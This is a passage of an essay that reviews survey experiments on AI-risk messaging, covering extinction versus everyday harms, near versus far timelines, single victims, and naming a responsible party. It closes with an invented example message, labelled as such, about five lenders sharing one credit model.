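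In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the protest research group Social Change Lab planned to measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results of its trial with British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are apparently relative to the top harm, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone, whichever harm they had read about.

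Extinction came last in both studies, which makes the result more believable. Environmental harm came first in Britain, but that is less encouraging for failures without a villain than it looks. The environmental complaint that has mobilised the most people is about data centres, which more than 800 community groups in the US are organising against. A data centre has an owner, an address and a planning meeting where neighbours can object, while applicants rejected by five lenders have no target as visible.

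A message that ranks last with the public may still be the right one for legislators, a smaller audience that can matter more. According to the same post, a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures by warning of extinction.

### Telling people that the harm is near

If people respond to what is close to their own lives, a warning that AI will soon take their jobs should alarm them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many occupations, from nurses to software engineers. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. A control group read no date.

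UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, the warnings raised concern about unemployment from new technology but did not increase support for any of the policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption.

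That doesn't show that 2060 frightens people more than 2026, since the two effects may be nearly the same size. The finding also doesn't contradict the ranking of messages, because Menon and Zhang varied the date and kept the subject fixed. People may find jobs the most compelling subject and still not change their minds after one more warning, especially if they have already heard many.

Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a familiar harm will create political demand as soon as people hear that it is close. Failures that have already happened may create demand more easily because they don't depend on a forecast. A reader doesn't have to trust anyone's guess about 2026 or 2060 to accept that the cancer algorithm in Pennsylvania failed to prompt conversations that patients needed.

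### Arguments with and without a hostile machine

The research group AI Impacts made a more direct comparison in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rose by a little over one percentage point.

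Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates the most. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as the claim that AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals, raised them less. This looks promising for anyone who wants to warn about failures without a villain.

The two groups of arguments don't line up well with that distinction, though. As AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* explains them, two of the three most effective arguments leave plenty of room for a human villain. One is that people who gain much more power may choose a future that others would consider catastrophic, and the other is that AI will make destructive technologies easier to invent and obtain. Only the third, that events will move too fast for people to make real choices, clearly has no culprit. AI Impacts' "new agents" group, meanwhile, includes an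 argument that people will hand over most decisions to more competent machines and so lose control of the future, which is very close to gradual disempowerment.

The argument from competition did poorly. According to this argument, competitors can end up with results that none of them wants, and AI will make the competition more intense. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this mechanism when they describe firms replacing workers because their rivals do. The argument may have done poorly because nobody in it means any harm. But it is also very abstract, with nothing for the reader to picture except a passing mention of nuclear weapons.

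A control argument suggests that the whole ranking is weak evidence. AI Impacts told some people that they were about to read an argument that AI might threaten humanity, and then argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. As a control should, this argument did poorly at raising estimates, ranking third worst, but people rated it the third most compelling. The samples were also small. If the 500 people were spread evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and typically about nine of them raised their estimate while seven lowered it, so a handful of people could change the order.

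Including counterarguments affected people's estimates more than the choice of argument did. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A balanced article about either kind of failure may therefore persuade fewer people than a one-sided one.

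### One victim instead of a statistic

A victim might give people something to picture when an abstract argument doesn't. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward ran for an honours thesis to test this. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read a short story about one danger, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or chemical weapons designed with AI. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the size of the problem.

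All the stories raised concern about AI, but those with a single victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the study's scale. Vividness accounted for most of this difference in the analysis. Participants found the single-victim stories more vivid, and the difference that remained after adjusting for vividness was small enough to be chance. But Ward couldn't randomly assign how vivid a story felt, so another feature of the stories that accompanies vividness might explain the difference.

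Biased facial recognition comes close to being a failure without a villain, since it can lead police to arrest the wrong person without its makers intending it. But the most compelling story was about an imaginary victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Someone usually releases a nerve agent, so that story probably has a villain. The study shows that a victim helps a little, but it does not establish how much a villain adds.

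First-person stories can also fail to engage people. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, the message that lowered the average for mental health came from someone whose AI therapist was good "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". It had a victim and was easy enough to picture, but people often chose it as the least compelling of the four. Perhaps they found it hard to believe, or hard to imagine happening to them.

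### Making the reader the victim

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write stories about themselves. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects that person, and suggests phrases as the person writes the rest. Neither of their two experiments was about AI risk. In one, with 1,007 people, the writer faced a 14-month wait in the story for a specialist doctor because of cuts to grants for training specialists. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's day. For comparison, some people read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

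People who wrote about themselves felt closer to the problem than people who read the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy views differed much more between the two topics, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who wrote the satellite story was more supportive of protecting satellites than about 71% of those who read the expert's version. For science funding, the figure is about 56%.

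Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the satellite story changed more minds because fewer people had settled views about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. Even on science funding, people who said they knew little about the subject changed their views more. This is good news for warnings about correlated error, because hardly anyone has taken a side on it.

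The satellite story had an attacker, while nobody intended the 14-month wait in the science funding story. The attacker might help explain why people who wrote about satellites ended up so much more supportive than people who wrote about meeting a celebrity. That gap was 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for science funding, and the smaller gap could be chance. The attacker can't easily explain why writing worked better than reading, because the expert's satellite story had one too.

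In the satellite experiment, about 35% of the comments on what had worked were about discovering everyday reliance on satellites, often for card payments. One participant wrote, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems." A shared lending model is a similar hidden dependency. An exercise on correlated error might take people through a month in which a bank, a landlord and an insurer all consult one model about them.

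In the funding experiment, about 13% of the comments on what had gone wrong came from participants who became so absorbed in their own troubles that they paid less attention to funding policy. Others didn't believe the 14-month wait, although the same detail helped many people imagine the problem. A story about a rejected applicant could fail in the same ways if readers remember only her bad luck or decide that no bank would make such a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the writing, so they can't tell how long the effect lasted.

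Drift is also a difficult subject because readers may be contributing to it. People who rely on AI summaries may not want to see themselves in a story about a clerk who stopped checking them. Engagious similarly found that "dehumanizing" scored better than "making people dumber", which users didn't think applied to them. Readers would probably find it easier to identify with a patient harmed by an unchecked summary.

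### What a villain supplies that a victim does not

A villain supplies the cause, the blame and the remedy, which are three of the four parts of a frame that Entman lists. A victim shows that the harm is real and matters, but not what caused it or what anyone should do about it.

The deaths of two American teenagers show how much attention a victim can attract. Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide, and news coverage connected their deaths with AI chatbots. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, internet searches for AI regulation stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the 2023 summit in Britain, then rose in late August 2025 amid the coverage of Raine's death. Nobody intended his death, but a lawsuit followed, so the story had a defendant even without a villain. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that searches are volatile, and their data end in September,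 so the rise doesn't show that the attention lasted.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes an older British case that did hold public attention. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had recommended to her, and a coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. The post argues that public debate then moved from bad content to the platform's design, and credits the case with helping to produce the broad Online Safety Act. The coroner's finding can't have prompted the bill, which was already before Parliament, but her father had been campaigning for years by then. The case suggests that a victim can keep people's attention on a design that no one meant to be harmful, at least when a company could change it.

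The company may matter because readers can be angry at it. In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The trial didn't randomly assign anger, so people who are ready to act may simply be angrier to begin with. Even so, a story that only makes readers sad for the applicant might not lead to any petitions. People can be angry about negligence as well as malice, but they need to know who was negligent.

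Tests of policy messages in the UK support this. *UK Compass* reports on a December 2025 survey, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults, in which some respondents rated five messages moment by moment. The top-scoring messages all said who was responsible, what that would mean in practice and how to put it right. Hopeful messages that didn't say who would bring about the improvement were popular at first, but did badly once people had thought about them. The five messages differ in too many ways to show that naming an actor made the difference, but the results are evidence against the idea that a warning about AI can work without naming anyone in particular.

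If a message has no villain, listeners may supply one. In the survey, 68% expected AI mainly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Kirstie, a parent in one of the focus groups, described ordinary people becoming reliant on the technology, after which "they'll cut corners so they don't have to pay anyone's salaries". Her account closely resembles gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that somebody has planned it. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, a participant from Illinois likewise blamed rich people who "just see dollar signs". Gradual disempowerment is evidently not too abstract for the public, but people may think someone is planning it.

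That would be a false picture like the one critics blame on *The Terminator*, except that the villains would be billionaires instead of robots. It could also lead to the wrong remedy, because replacing a greedy executive with a kind one would not stop a firm from losing business to rivals that automate faster. But greed and competition can both contribute to the problem, and a campaign against powerful companies might produce rules that help with either.

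A writer can name someone responsible for preventing the harm instead of inventing a villain who wants it or doesn't care about it. A regulator that has never compared five lenders' decisions may have acted in good faith, and readers can still demand that it start. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives advocates compatible advice, which is to explain that people are involved at every step of an AI process and to use real examples of the communities that AI harms, so that audiences see a problem that policy can fix.

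A victim can probably do part of a villain's work, then, if the message also explains the cause and names somebody who could act. Nobody appears to have tested this on drift or correlated error. The following message about the five lenders is an untested illustration, and the woman in it is invented:

> Denise Cole has driven a school bus for 19 years and has never missed a rent payment. Last spring, five lenders refused her a car loan. She assumed she had done something wrong, but all five had used the same computer model, which did not count any of the bills she had paid under her married name. Each lender had checked the model and found it was usually right, but no one had checked whether all five were turning away the same people. The financial regulator could compare their decisions once a year, and readers could ask it to start.
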